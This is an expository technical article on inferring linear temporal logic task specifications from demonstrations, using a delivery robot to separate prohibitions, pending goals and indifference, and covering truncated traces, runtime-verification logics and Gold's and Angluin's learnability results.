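# Inferring temporal task specifications from demonstrations, and telling goals from constraints

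## Task specifications in temporal logic and how demonstrations reveal them

A temporal task specification states precisely what an agent must eventually do, what it must never do, and in what order it must act. Engineers write these specifications for robots, aircraft, hardware and software, very often as formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for sequences that Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. Specification inference starts from demonstrations, which are recorded executions of a task that someone considers acceptable, and looks for the formula that the demonstrator was trying to satisfy.

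Neider and Roy (2025), in their survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, point out that virtually all techniques for verifying a system require a usable specification, and that writing one by hand is tedious and error-prone. This has led to interest in inferring specifications automatically from recordings of the system at work, which are often much easier to obtain.

### Propositions and traces

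A proposition is a statement that is either true or false at a given moment. For a delivery robot in an office building, three propositions might be *delivered* (the parcel has reached its recipient, and once this is true it stays true), *charged* (the battery is above a set level) and *storeroom* (the robot is in the storeroom). A labelling function takes the robot's full state at one moment, including details such as its coordinates and battery voltage, and returns the set of propositions that hold then. Applying it to every moment in a recording gives a sequence of these sets, called a trace. In the trace {charged}, {}, {delivered}, the robot starts with a charged battery, then none of the propositions holds, and then the parcel has arrived and the battery is still low.

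The meaning of "at the next step" depends on when a new step begins. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, start a new step only when some proposition changes its value, and mention sampling at fixed intervals as a common alternative. Ten minutes of waiting at a door is one step under their convention and six hundred steps with a sample every second. The labelling function also limits what anyone can infer. If it has no proposition for a wet floor, no inferred formula can mention wet floors, however carefully the demonstrator avoided them.

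### The operators

LTL adds four common operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). All the traces in this table are finished runs.

| Formula | Meaning | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F delivered | eventually, at some step, *delivered* holds | {charged}, {}, {delivered} | {charged}, {charged}, {} |
| G ¬storeroom | always, at every step, the robot is outside the storeroom | {charged}, {}, {delivered} | {charged}, {storeroom}, {delivered} |
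| X charged | *charged* holds at the next step, here the second | {}, {charged}, {delivered} | {charged}, {}, {delivered} |
| ¬delivered U charged | *delivered* stays false until a step where *charged* holds, and such a step does come | {}, {charged}, {charged, delivered} | {}, {delivered}, {charged, delivered} |

Only X and U need definitions of their own. Write π, i ⊨ φ for "formula φ holds at step i of trace π", counting steps from 0. Then:

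- π, i ⊨ p, for a proposition p, when p is among the propositions true at step i;
- π, i ⊨ ¬φ when φ does not hold at step i, and π, i ⊨ φ ∧ ψ when both φ and ψ do;
- π, i ⊨ X φ when there is a step i + 1 and π, i + 1 ⊨ φ;
- π, i ⊨ φ U ψ when there is a step j ≥ i with π, j ⊨ ψ, and π, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j.

F φ is shorthand for true U φ, and G φ for ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at step 0. The "until" operator U is strong, meaning that its second argument must eventually hold, so a robot that never charges its battery violates ¬delivered U charged even if it never delivers anything. The weaker version, W, does not have this requirement.

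Much of the logic's usefulness comes from nesting operators. G (request → F delivered) requires a delivery after every request, and G F charged requires a robot that runs forever to recharge infinitely often. The order of the symbols matters. G ¬storeroom bans the storeroom, whereas ¬G storeroom only bans spending the entire run there. The worked example of Tumova and colleagues gets this order wrong. The part of the formula that should keep their robot off an epoxy floor is ¬G epoxy, which a robot satisfies by being off the floor for a single step.

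### Endless runs and finished ones

Pnueli's logic was meant for systems that run indefinitely, so its traces are infinite and there is always a next step. Robots usually finish their tasks. LTLf keeps the same syntax but interprets it over complete finite traces, and De Giacomo and Vardi showed in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013) that this changes the meaning of some familiar formulas. At the last step, X φ is false for any φ because there is no next step, so ¬X true is true only at the last step. On an infinite trace, G F φ means that φ keeps recurring, but on a finite trace it means that φ holds at the last step. A patrol requirement carried over unchanged from LTL to LTLf therefore becomes a requirement about where the robot stops. F G φ, which on an infinite trace means that φ holds permanently from some point on, also means on a finite trace that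 φ holds at the last step.

An older way to handle runs that end is to repeat the final state forever and keep using infinite traces. The two conventions agree about G F and F G when these are applied to a plain proposition. They disagree about X, because repeating the final state gives the last step a successor.

### Safety and liveness

The everyday difference between a constraint and a goal corresponds to the standard mathematical distinction between safety and liveness properties. Leslie Lamport described this distinction informally in 1977, in terms in which a safety property rules out some "bad thing" and a liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions now in general use. It treats a property P as a set of infinite sequences of states, which here can be infinite traces.

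P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can extend to a trace in P. In symbols, for every trace σ outside P there is an i such that σᵢβ lies outside P for every infinite β, where σᵢ is the first i steps of σ. For example, G ¬storeroom is a safety property because once the robot enters the storeroom, nothing it does later can make the trace satisfy the formula.

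P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has at least one infinite continuation β with αβ in P. F delivered is an example, because however long the robot has gone without delivering the parcel, there is a continuation in which it does. The definition allows any sequence of states as a continuation, even a physically impossible one in which a robot with a wrecked motor delivers the parcel a moment later.

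Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider give "until" as an example and prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P, which consists of every trace whose finite prefixes can all be extended to traces in P. Let L contain every trace except those in P̄ but not in P. The intersection of P̄ and L is then exactly P. If L were not a liveness property, some finite prefix would have all its continuations in P̄ but outside P. Removing those continuations from P̄ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of P̄.

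The formula ¬storeroom U delivered requires staying out of the storeroom until the parcel has arrived, and also requires that the parcel does arrive. Its safety part is ¬storeroom W delivered. The liveness part from the proof is F (storeroom ∨ delivered), but the more natural F delivered gives the same intersection with the safety part, so the split is not unique. The example shows that a single formula can contain both a goal and a constraint, and that someone inferring the formula can get one right and the other wrong.

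Formulas can be roughly classified by their operators alone. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) gives the usual rule for formulas in which negation applies only to propositions. If the formula uses no temporal operators other than X, G, W and R ("release"), it expresses a safety property. If it uses none other than X, F, U and a strong form of release, it expresses a guarantee property, which means that every satisfying trace has a finite prefix that is enough to confirm the property.

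Confirmation and refutation matter because a recording may stop before the task does, which makes it neither an infinite trace nor a finished one. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue that one should treat such a recording as a finite prefix of ongoing behaviour and ask whether all, none or only some of its possible continuations satisfy the formula. A prefix can confirm F delivered but never refute it, and it can refute G ¬storeroom but never confirm it. No finite prefix can confirm or refute G (request → F delivered), since the robot may yet answer every request or ignore the next one. The recording {charged}, {delivered} satisfies G ¬storeroom and violates F storeroom if it is read as a finished run in LTLf, but it leaves both open if it is read as a prefix.

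### The inference problem

Specification inference always takes a set of demonstrations as input. Most methods also assume that the propositions and the labelling function are known, and search within a set of candidate formulas. The other inputs and the output vary between methods.

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines the problem as a triple (M, X, Φ). M is a model of the environment that gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another, X is the collection of demonstrations, and Φ is the set of candidate specifications. A solution is a specification φ in Φ with the highest probability Pr(φ | M, X). The environment model accounts for bad luck, since a competent demonstrator sometimes fails on a slippery floor. It can also be used to work out what a robot acting at random would have done.

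Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, do not use such a model. From a set D of traces, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable, they infer a probability distribution P(φ | D) over formulas φ. Adding up the probabilities of all the formulas that a new run satisfies gives a degree of confidence that the run is acceptable, whereas a single formula would give only a yes or no.

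In the version of the problem that Neider and Roy treat as standard, the task is to find the smallest formula that accepts every positive example and rejects every negative one. Without the size requirement, one can always build a formula that lists the differences between the positive and negative examples step by step, but such a formula does not generalise to new examples. Negative examples are often unavailable because collecting them can mean recording harmful behaviour, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. With positive examples alone, the smallest formula that fits is *true*, which every trace satisfies. Any method that learns only from positive examples therefore needs some further preference among the formulas that fit.

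### Why a formula

Two established alternatives to learning a formula are copying the demonstrator's policy, meaning the choice of action in each situation, and learning a reward function, which assigns numbers to states, then acting to collect as much reward as possible. A formula has the advantage that people can read it and software can check a run against it. Shah and colleagues compare the learner to someone watching a friend play a quest-based video game, who can tell whether a mission has succeeded long before being able to play it. A robot with such a test can try ways of doing the task that no demonstration contained. Programs that plan, build controllers with guarantees or monitor a system in operation can also take the formula as input.

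Formulas can also express requirements that depend on past events. In a grid world that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues devised, an agent must reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava, and if it has stepped into blue water, it must cross a brown drying tile before it recharges. Whether the agent may enter a yellow tile therefore depends on where it has been. A reward based only on the current state cannot express this, and including the whole past in the state makes the number of states grow exponentially. Formulas also make tasks easier to combine. A trace satisfies the conjunction of two formulas exactly when it satisfies both, whereas the behaviour that a weighted sum of two rewards produces depends on their relative scales and on how steeply the agent discounts the future.

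In the same grid world, a learned reward failed when the layout changed. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues left out the water and learned a reward from demonstrations of recharging while avoiding lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent maximising that reward behaved well. They then removed one recharging tile, and the best route under the same reward led through the lava. This is a small constructed case, and they grant that a different discount factor could have prevented the failure, but they object that someone would have to notice the problem and retune the agent. The specification G ¬lava, by contrast, excludes routes through lava in every layout.

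That firmness is a drawback when the formula is wrong, because a ban the demonstrator never intended also applies in every layout, and a conjunction carries it into every larger task built from the formula. Yes-or-no specifications are also awkward for matters of degree such as "run as fast as possible", though Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest rewriting some of these, for instance as "win the race".

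### Two origins

In software engineering, Ammons, Bodík and Larus (*Mining Specifications*, 2002) observed that programmers are reluctant to write formal specifications, so they built a tool to infer them from running programs. These specifications are protocols that code must obey when it uses an interface, such as opening a file before reading from it. Ammons and colleagues assumed that a working program is well enough debugged to give strong hints of the correct protocol. Their tool summarised frequent patterns of interaction as state machines, which an expert examined and refined before verification tools used them. According to the project's page, *Specification Mining*, the tool learns from execution traces because they contain fewer bugs than source code, and it takes a "vote" on common behaviour to protect the result against the bugs that remain. Ammons (2003) developed the approach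 into *Strauss*, a tool that infers many small specifications, each for a small part of an interface. A later miner, Texada, takes a formula template from the user and, according to Shah and colleagues, returns every instance of the template that a software log satisfies.

The other line comes from robotics and machine learning. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward from observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. Ng and Russell (2000) and Abbeel and Ng (2004) formulated inverse reinforcement learning as an optimisation problem. Because many rewards explain the same behaviour, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) applied the principle of maximum entropy. They considered the probability distributions over behaviour that match what the demonstrators achieved on average, and chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no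 further assumptions. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use the same method but replace the numerical reward with a specification, worth 1 if the whole trace satisfies it and 0 otherwise.

The difference in origin affects what counts as evidence. In mining, a pattern counts because it appears often in working programs. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes a demonstrator with a purpose, so a regularity is stronger evidence when it would have been unlikely without that purpose.

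### Five deliveries

Suppose that someone records the delivery robot five times and considers all five runs acceptable.

| Demonstration | Trace |
|---|---|
| 1 | {charged}, {charged}, {charged, delivered} |
| 2 | {charged}, {charged}, {}, {delivered} |
| 3 | {}, {charged}, {charged}, {charged, delivered} |
| 4 | {charged}, {charged, delivered} |
| 5 | {}, {}, {charged}, {charged}, {delivered} |

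In all five runs, the robot delivers the parcel and never enters the storeroom. The battery is also charged at some step before the delivery, even in the two runs that begin with it low. Treated as complete runs, all five traces satisfy F delivered, G ¬storeroom and ¬delivered U charged. They therefore satisfy every conjunction of these three formulas, which gives eight different specifications, counting the empty conjunction, *true*. The demonstrator may have had any of the eight in mind, or another specification, such as keeping out of the storeroom only while carrying the parcel. The traces don't show why the robot stayed out of the storeroom. It may be forbidden, a visit may still have been due when the recording stopped, or the task may have nothing to do with it.

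## What an event's absence from demonstrations can mean

None of the five deliveries includes a visit to the storeroom. Write r for the proposition *storeroom*, and ψ for everything else the task requires, such as delivering the parcel. Three specifications then fit the absence of r:

- Prohibition, ψ ∧ G ¬r: the robot must never enter the storeroom.
- Pending goal, ψ ∧ F r: the robot must visit the storeroom at some point, and had not yet done so when the recording stopped.
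- Indifference, ψ alone: the task has no requirement about the storeroom, and the robot had no reason to go there.

Other candidates exist, but these three differ most in how an agent following them would act. The prohibition, G ¬r, is the negation of the pending goal, F r, so every infinite or finished trace satisfies exactly one of them. Indifference allows every such trace. Whether a recording without r settles the choice between prohibition and pending goal depends on why the recording ended.

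### Undecided prefixes

In runtime verification, software monitors a running system and reports whether its behaviour satisfies a given property. The monitor has access to only part of a run, so it may be too early to tell. To handle such cases, *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) uses LTL₃, a logic with the syntax of LTL and three possible verdicts. After a finite prefix, the verdict on a formula is true if all infinite continuations satisfy the formula, false if none does, and inconclusive if only some do.

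Let t be any prefix in which r never holds. If t continues with empty steps forever, r never holds, so the trace satisfies G ¬r and violates F r. If t continues instead with a step in which r holds, the trace satisfies F r and violates G ¬r, whatever follows. Each formula has a continuation that satisfies it and another that violates it, so both verdicts on t are inconclusive. This is true whatever the length of t, so ten hours without a storeroom visit are as inconclusive as ten seconds. Adding more truncated recordings without a visit doesn't settle either formula.

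If a formula is inconclusive on a truncated recording, so is its negation, because any continuation that satisfies one violates the other. The formula F r ∨ G ¬r is true of every trace, so its verdict is true before the first step, even though both of its parts are inconclusive. F a ∨ F b, where a and b are unrelated propositions, also has two inconclusive parts at that point, but the whole formula is inconclusive too. A program that tests candidate formulas against truncated recordings therefore cannot compute the verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts. Amjad and colleagues instead compute, for each part, the set of prefixes that confirm it and the set that refute it, and then combine these sets.

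A monitor uses these verdicts to judge a run against a given formula. Someone inferring a specification assumes that the run is acceptable and uses the verdicts to judge the formula instead. A verdict of false eliminates the formula, while true and inconclusive both leave it as a candidate. If a demonstration does enter the storeroom, the verdict on F r is true, but the task may not have required the visit.

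Several other logics assign truth values to finite traces, and they disagree about a trace without r.

| Logic | How it treats the end of the trace | G ¬r | F r |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL₃ | the run goes on, nobody knows how | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| LTLf | the run is over | true | false |
| Weak view | anything still owed counts as met | true | true |
| Strong view | anything still owed counts as broken | false | false |
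| RV-LTL | the run goes on, with a presumption | presumably true | presumably false |

Eisner, Fisman and colleagues defined the weak and strong views in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* to handle simulations that stop early and hardware that resets mid-run. The weak view comes close to what a learner with truncated recordings needs, because it keeps both candidates. But it sometimes accepts formulas that no continuation can satisfy. At the last recorded step, for example, it accepts X false, which requires a contradiction to hold at the next step. LTL₃ gives that formula the verdict false.

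*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) sets out conditions for judging such logics, two of which concern how a run might continue. Impartiality forbids a verdict of true or false while some continuation could change it. Anticipation requires a verdict as soon as all continuations would lead to the same one. A logic with only two truth values cannot be impartial, because it has to call every undecided formula either true or false. A learner that applies a two-valued test to truncated recordings therefore depends on an assumption about how each run would have continued, whether or not its designer considered it.

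RV-LTL, which they propose in the same work, makes the assumption explicit. It keeps the definite verdicts of LTL₃ but replaces "inconclusive" with the verdict the formula would receive if the run were over, marked as a presumption. They motivate this with the property that every request is eventually acknowledged, which should be "presumably true" if the trace ends with every request acknowledged and "presumably false" if it ends with a request outstanding. In the storeroom example, the same rule makes it "presumably true" that the robot will keep out.

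Amjad and colleagues object that RV-LTL uses a logic of finished runs to evaluate unfinished ones, and that the results can be arbitrary. In their example, a light that alternates between on and off satisfies G F on, the property that the light is on infinitely often, yet the RV-LTL verdict is "presumably false" whenever the observation ends while the light is off. This may be tolerable for a monitor, since the next observation can revise the verdict. An inferred specification is harder to revise once other programs use it, and it would be unfortunate if its content depended on when the recording ended.

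### What completeness adds

If the demonstrations are complete, LTLf is the right logic. F r is then false of every run without r, so the pending goal can be ruled out. One complete run without r is enough, provided that all the demonstrations are of the same task. For example, if the first four deliveries broke off early and only the fifth ran to its end without r, the fifth is enough to rule out F r.

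Prohibition and indifference both remain possible. Further runs without r cannot logically rule out either one, because every trace that satisfies ψ ∧ G ¬r also satisfies ψ. A long series of such runs may still make prohibition more probable, by an amount that depends on how often a robot with no reason to avoid the storeroom would pass through it.

A trace does not show whether it is complete. The trace {charged}, {charged}, {charged, delivered} would look the same whether the robot had finished its task or the recording had stopped because the disk was full. Completeness also depends on the task. A recording that ends when the parcel arrives covers the whole delivery but only part of a working shift, in which the robot might also have to return an empty crate to the storeroom. Whoever collects the demonstrations has to specify whether each trace is complete for the task, and a method that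 takes only traces as input cannot use this information.

A learner that treats truncated recordings as complete can discard the task's real goal. Suppose a timer stops every recording before the parcel arrives, giving traces such as {charged}, {charged}, {}. Read as complete, these traces make F delivered false and G ¬delivered true, so the learner rejects delivery as a goal and keeps a ban on it as a serious candidate. The opposite mistake, treating complete runs as truncated, never eliminates a true requirement, but it prevents the learner from ruling out any unmet goal. Visiting any place the robot has never been therefore remains a candidate goal.

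A deadline makes truncated recordings more useful. The requirement to visit the storeroom within n steps of the start is r ∨ X r ∨ … ∨ Xⁿ r, where Xⁿ stands for n copies of X. A prefix of n + 1 steps without r refutes it. Amjad and colleagues call a property strongly monitorable if a finite observation always settles whether it holds, and they prove that these are exactly the properties that are both safety and guarantee properties. Adding a deadline turns an eventual goal into one of them. But the learner must get the deadline from another source because, as ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026) point out in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, finitely many ordinary examples cannot separate F r from all of its versions with a deadline.

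### Goals whose trigger never occurred

A complete run without r rules out a requirement that every run include r, but not a requirement that applies only in certain circumstances. Suppose that the robot's instructions contain G (alarm → F evacuate), which requires it to leave the building after any alarm, and that no alarm rang during the recordings. Because "alarm" is false at every step, the implication holds at every step and each trace satisfies the formula. The same traces also satisfy G (alarm → G ¬evacuate), which requires the robot to stay inside once an alarm has rung. In LTLf, three short runs compare as follows.

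| Complete trace | G (alarm → F evacuate) | G (alarm → G ¬evacuate) | G ¬evacuate | F evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {}, {}, {delivered} | true | true | true | false |
| {}, {alarm}, {evacuate} | true | false | false | true |
| {}, {alarm}, {} | false | true | true | false |

A thousand quiet runs like the one in the top row would eliminate only F evacuate. Two opposite rules about what to do in an emergency would remain possible, as would a complete ban on evacuating.

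The same pattern causes problems in verification, where it is called antecedent failure. *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (2012) describes it as a formula of the form G (ψ → ψ′) holding of a system only because ψ is never true in any execution. An engineer who reads that the formula was verified may then believe that the system responds correctly to ψ, although ψ never occurs.

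Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, gives a test for this that also applies to demonstrations. He works with reinforcement learning, where the specification is known, and asks whether a trained agent ever used a particular clause. In his running example, an agent crosses a frozen lake to a goal, avoiding holes, under the formula F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset). Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through a tile labelled *act* and later one labelled *reset*, while the other never touches *act*. Both satisfy the formula, and an ordinary evaluation would score them equally.

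The test checks whether a successful path would still satisfy the formula if *reset* were impossible. Replacing *reset* with "false" turns the last clause into G ¬act. The path that avoids *act* still passes, but the path through *act* fails because it depended on the later reset. A path that avoids *act* therefore cannot help someone who sees only the demonstrations distinguish "reset after acting" from "never act". In the alarm example, replacing F evacuate with "false" leaves G ¬alarm, which the quiet run satisfies. Only runs like {}, {alarm}, {evacuate} give any evidence about what an alarm requires.

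Longer recordings help less here than they do with the storeroom. A prefix without r leaves F r undecided, but a visit a minute later would decide it. No finite continuation of any prefix can confirm or refute G (alarm → F evacuate), and the same is true of the earlier rule about requests and deliveries. Bauer and colleagues call such prefixes "ugly", in contrast to "good" prefixes, which confirm a property, and "bad" ones, which refute it. Testing the alarm rule requires either complete runs in which an alarm rings or a deadline for leaving the building, which would turn the formula into a safety property.

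Visiting the storeroom may be a goal of this kind. If the robot has to fetch new packaging whenever a parcel is damaged, the formula is G (damaged → F r), and five complete deliveries of undamaged parcels satisfy it without a visit to the storeroom. If the labelling function has no proposition for damage, the learner cannot even express the requirement. When a later recording includes a visit to the storeroom, the learner cannot tell from the trace why the robot went there.

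### Goals the demonstrator failed to reach

Demonstrators also fail, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues allow for in their model of the environment. Suppose the robot does have to visit the storeroom, but the lock on the door responds with probability q on each run, and the robot gives up and finishes its delivery when the lock fails. If the runs are independent, the probability that all five lack r is (1 − q)⁵. This is one in 100,000 when q = 0.9, so the absence of r is close to proof that there was no such goal, but it is about 0.33 when q = 0.2, so the absence is only weak evidence.

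In this setting, a complete run without r makes F r less probable, by an amount that depends on the environment, but no longer eliminates it. The conclusion also depends on what counts as an acceptable demonstration. If "acceptable" means that the run satisfied the specification, failed runs do not belong in the collection, and a run without r rules out F r. F r remains possible if "acceptable" means that a competent demonstrator made a proper attempt, since the collection can then include failed runs. Richer propositions can help. For example, a trace that includes *at the storeroom door* shows an attempt that a trace of completed visits leaves out.

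Faulty recording has much the same effect, since the robot may have visited the storeroom while the sensor was down. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) allow for this by grouping each recorded trace with all the traces that differ from it in at most k truth values. A formula fits a positive recording if it accepts at least one trace in the group. They aim to recover the true formula from damaged data, and in their experiments they come closer to it than existing methods do.

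The tolerance, however, makes it harder to refute claims about a single event such as r. Take k = 1, which allows one truth value in each trace to be wrong, and the fourth delivery, {charged}, {charged, delivered}. Six traces differ from it in exactly one truth value, and two of those contain r. F r therefore fits this recording and, by the same reasoning, every recording without r, however complete. The prohibition also fits a recording with a single storeroom step, because changing one truth value gives a trace with none.

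### Events present in every demonstration

An event that occurs in every demonstration raises a similar question. In all five deliveries, *charged* holds at some step, which rules out G ¬charged. This would be true even if the recordings were truncated, because no continuation of a trace can satisfy G ¬charged once *charged* has held. F charged may be part of the task, or the demonstrator may simply have liked to start with a full battery. More runs with a charged battery cannot settle which by logic alone, because any trace that satisfies ψ ∧ F charged also satisfies ψ.

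An event can recur without being required for reasons other than habit in the everyday sense. Bacchiani lists several for trained agents, and they apply to demonstrators too. The environment may force the event, as when the only corridor to the recipient runs past an automatic charging point. If the robot could not have done the task without charging, the presence of *charged* in every run is no evidence that the specification requires it. The event may also serve another aim. For example, a robot may charge in order to arrive sooner, because its motor is faster on a full battery.

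To find out whether the environment left a trained agent any choice, Bacchiani computes what he calls the environmental floor, the smallest share of successful runs on which the clause has no effect, among all policies that succeed often enough. A high floor means that the environment, not the agent, is the reason the clause has no effect. He also proves that a weaker and a stronger training objective can share perfect solutions. An agent that has to deliver and charge may then behave exactly like one that only has to deliver, and even flawless demonstrations would not distinguish them.

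The order of events raises the same doubt. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) considers two demonstrations of a task with the formula (¬p₂ U p₁) ∧ F p₂, which requires reaching region p₂, but only after p₁. If the learner assumes only that the demonstrator chose a permitted plan and followed it efficiently, several formulas remain consistent with both demonstrations. Assuming that the demonstrator chose the best plan overall rules out many of them, because the task must then explain any detour. The same assumption would make the absence of r more informative if the robot took a long way round the storeroom. But it is a strong assumption, since the demonstrator may not have known the shortcut.

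### Which observations refute which reading

With accurate recordings and a demonstrator who does not fail, one suitable observation is enough to refute each reading.

| Reading | One observation that refutes it | Records that cannot refute it |
|---|---|---|
| r is forbidden | an acceptable run that enters the storeroom, complete or truncated | any number of runs without r |
| r is a goal | an acceptable complete run without r | any number of truncated runs |
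| r is a goal after some trigger | an acceptable complete run in which the trigger occurs and r does not follow | any number of runs without the trigger, or of truncated runs |
| r does not matter | an unacceptable run whose only fault is that it includes r, or that it lacks r | any number of acceptable runs |

The rows for a goal and for indifference apply unchanged to an event that occurs in every demonstration. For example, an acceptable complete run in which the battery is never charged would show that charging was a habit.

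Every recording of a task that never ends is truncated. If a patrol robot is supposed to run indefinitely, no finite recording can refute F r ("eventually r"), because r could still occur after the recording stops.

Indifference is hard to refute for a different reason. It allows everything that the rest of the task allows, so only a rejected run can count against it. Someone also has to know that nothing else was wrong with that run, which is easiest when an accepted run differs from it only in r. Such pairs are rare in practice, as are negative examples in general. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that when a system's workings are hidden, the only runs available are often ones it can produce. Asking the demonstrator to judge one run with a visit and one without would supply the missing labels.

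### What each mistake costs

Confusing a prohibition with a goal is the most complete mistake, because no finished run can satisfy both specifications. If visiting the storeroom was a goal and the learner infers a ban, or the reverse, an agent that follows the inferred formula perfectly will fail the true task every time.

The two failures differ in how long they can be corrected. An unmet goal can still be met while a run continues, so a supervisor who notices that the robot is avoiding the storeroom can send it there. Once the robot has entered a forbidden room, no continuation satisfies the ban. This gives some reason to prefer a false ban to a false goal when the evidence is balanced. The reason is limited because a goal can become impossible in practice while the logic still allows it to be met. For example, a robot that has inferred G ¬evacuate from a year of recordings with no emergencies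 will stay in a burning building, and it may be too late to leave by the time anyone notices.

Mistakes that involve indifference are partial. If the learner infers a ban where none was intended, every run that satisfies the inferred specification also satisfies the true one. However, the agent takes longer routes, and it may find no solution in a building where the only way to the recipient leads through the storeroom. An invented goal leads to unnecessary visits, and it can also make the task impossible if the storeroom door is locked.

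The effects of overlooking a real requirement are less predictable. An agent that has missed a ban on entering the storeroom may stay out of it for months because its routes lie elsewhere, then drive through it when a corridor closes. An agent that has missed the goal of visiting the storeroom usually fails from the start, since it goes there only if something else takes it there. The missed ban is therefore harder to detect by watching the agent, because its runs look just like the original demonstrations until the corridor closes.

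## When examples are enough to single out a formula

A learner may have to choose among many more formulas than prohibition, pending goal and indifference, and an observation that rules out one formula can leave many others possible. Since the 1960s, learning theorists have studied which collections of hypotheses a learner can tell apart from examples. Most of their results concern formal languages, which are sets of strings. These results also apply to complete demonstrations if we treat each finite trace as a string and the set of traces that satisfy an LTLf formula as a language.

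### Too permissive and too strict

The formula *true* fits any set of demonstrations, so Roy and colleagues call learning from positive examples alone an ill-posed problem. Further acceptable runs cannot rule out *true* or any other formula whose only error is being too permissive, such as F delivered when the task also bans the storeroom.

Always preferring the strictest formula fails in the opposite way, because LTLf can describe a single trace completely. For the fourth delivery, {charged}, {charged, delivered}, the description is

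charged ∧ ¬delivered ∧ ¬storeroom ∧ X (charged ∧ delivered ∧ ¬storeroom ∧ ¬X true),

where ¬X true marks the last step. Joining five such descriptions with "or" gives a formula that accepts the five recorded deliveries and nothing else. It would reject a sixth delivery that took a few steps longer than any of them. Roy and colleagues avoid this result by looking for a strict formula below a size limit.

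### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold's *Language identification in the limit* (1967) studies whether a learner given enough examples, as demonstrations are here, eventually settles on the right language. Gold was partly motivated by wanting to understand how children learn to speak. His learner receives an endless sequence of examples and names a hypothesis after each one. A text for a language is a sequence of all its strings and no others, in any order and with any number of repetitions. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, on every text for it, the hypothesis eventually stops changing and is correct. It identifies a class of languages if it does this for every language in the class. The learner need not know that it has finished, and *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) points out that in general nobody can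 decide whether the current hypothesis is the final one.

Gold proved that no learner can identify a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. Suppose some learner could, and let w₁, w₂, w₃, … be the strings of the infinite language L. We show the learner w₁ repeatedly until it names {w₁}. It must eventually do so, because w₁ repeated forever is a text for the finite language {w₁}. We then repeat w₂ until the learner names {w₁, w₂}, which it must do for the same reason, and continue in the same way with w₃ and the rest. The whole sequence contains every string of L and no others, so it is a text for L. But the learner changes its hypothesis infinitely often on this text, so it does not identify L.

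LTLf meets both conditions of the theorem. A formula can define any finite set of traces by joining a complete description of each trace with "or", and the formula F delivered accepts infinitely many traces. Therefore, no learner can identify every LTLf formula from acceptable runs alone. This holds even with unlimited computing power, so a faster algorithm would not help.

The theorem does not rule out success for a learner that considers only finite languages, since such a learner can output the set of strings it has seen so far. This is of little use for tasks, because a delivery robot can usually take any number of steps. It is more useful to ask which classes between these extremes a learner can identify.

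### Tell-tales

In 1980, Dana Angluin gave a condition for when a class of languages can be identified from examples. A tell-tale for a language L is a finite set T of strings from L such that no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L. A learner can identify the class only if every language in it has a tell-tale. If there is also a program that lists the members of each tell-tale, a computable learner exists.

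Once the learner has seen the tell-tale T, it can adopt L without getting stuck on a wrong guess. If L is wrong, the true language isn't a smaller one inside L, so it contains some string outside L, and that string will eventually appear. If L has no tell-tale, any finite set of examples that leads the learner to L also fits a smaller language in the class, and no example from that smaller language will contradict L.

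The condition rules out some very simple classes. One consists of F p and, for every n, the formula Dₙ = p ∨ X p ∨ … ∨ Xⁿ p, which requires p to occur within n steps. In any finite set of traces that satisfy F p, p first occurs in every trace by some step N. All these traces then also satisfy D_N, which is stricter than F p. F p therefore has no tell-tale, and no learner can identify this class from acceptable runs. Gold's theorem alone does not show this, because no formula in the class defines a finite language.

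Other infinite classes are learnable, though a small change in a class's definition can make it unlearnable. Lange and colleagues describe a result by Angluin about patterns built from single letters by joining and repeating. If "repeat" means at least once, each string fits only finitely many patterns, and a learner can identify the class. No learner can do so if "repeat" also allows zero times and the alphabet has at least two letters.

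### Why a finite class escapes

If there are finitely many candidates, each has a tell-tale. We can build one for a candidate φ by choosing, for each stricter rival, one trace that φ accepts and the rival rejects. With m candidates that accept different sets of traces, this tell-tale contains at most m − 1 traces.

A simple learner can discard each candidate that a demonstration violates and output a remaining candidate for which no strictly stricter one is left. Suppose φ is correct and the demonstrations eventually include every trace it accepts. Any candidate that rejects one of those traces will then be discarded. Only φ and more permissive formulas remain, so φ is the strictest, and the learner outputs it from then on. Limiting the size of formulas, or fixing a list of templates over known propositions, is enough to make the class of candidates finite.

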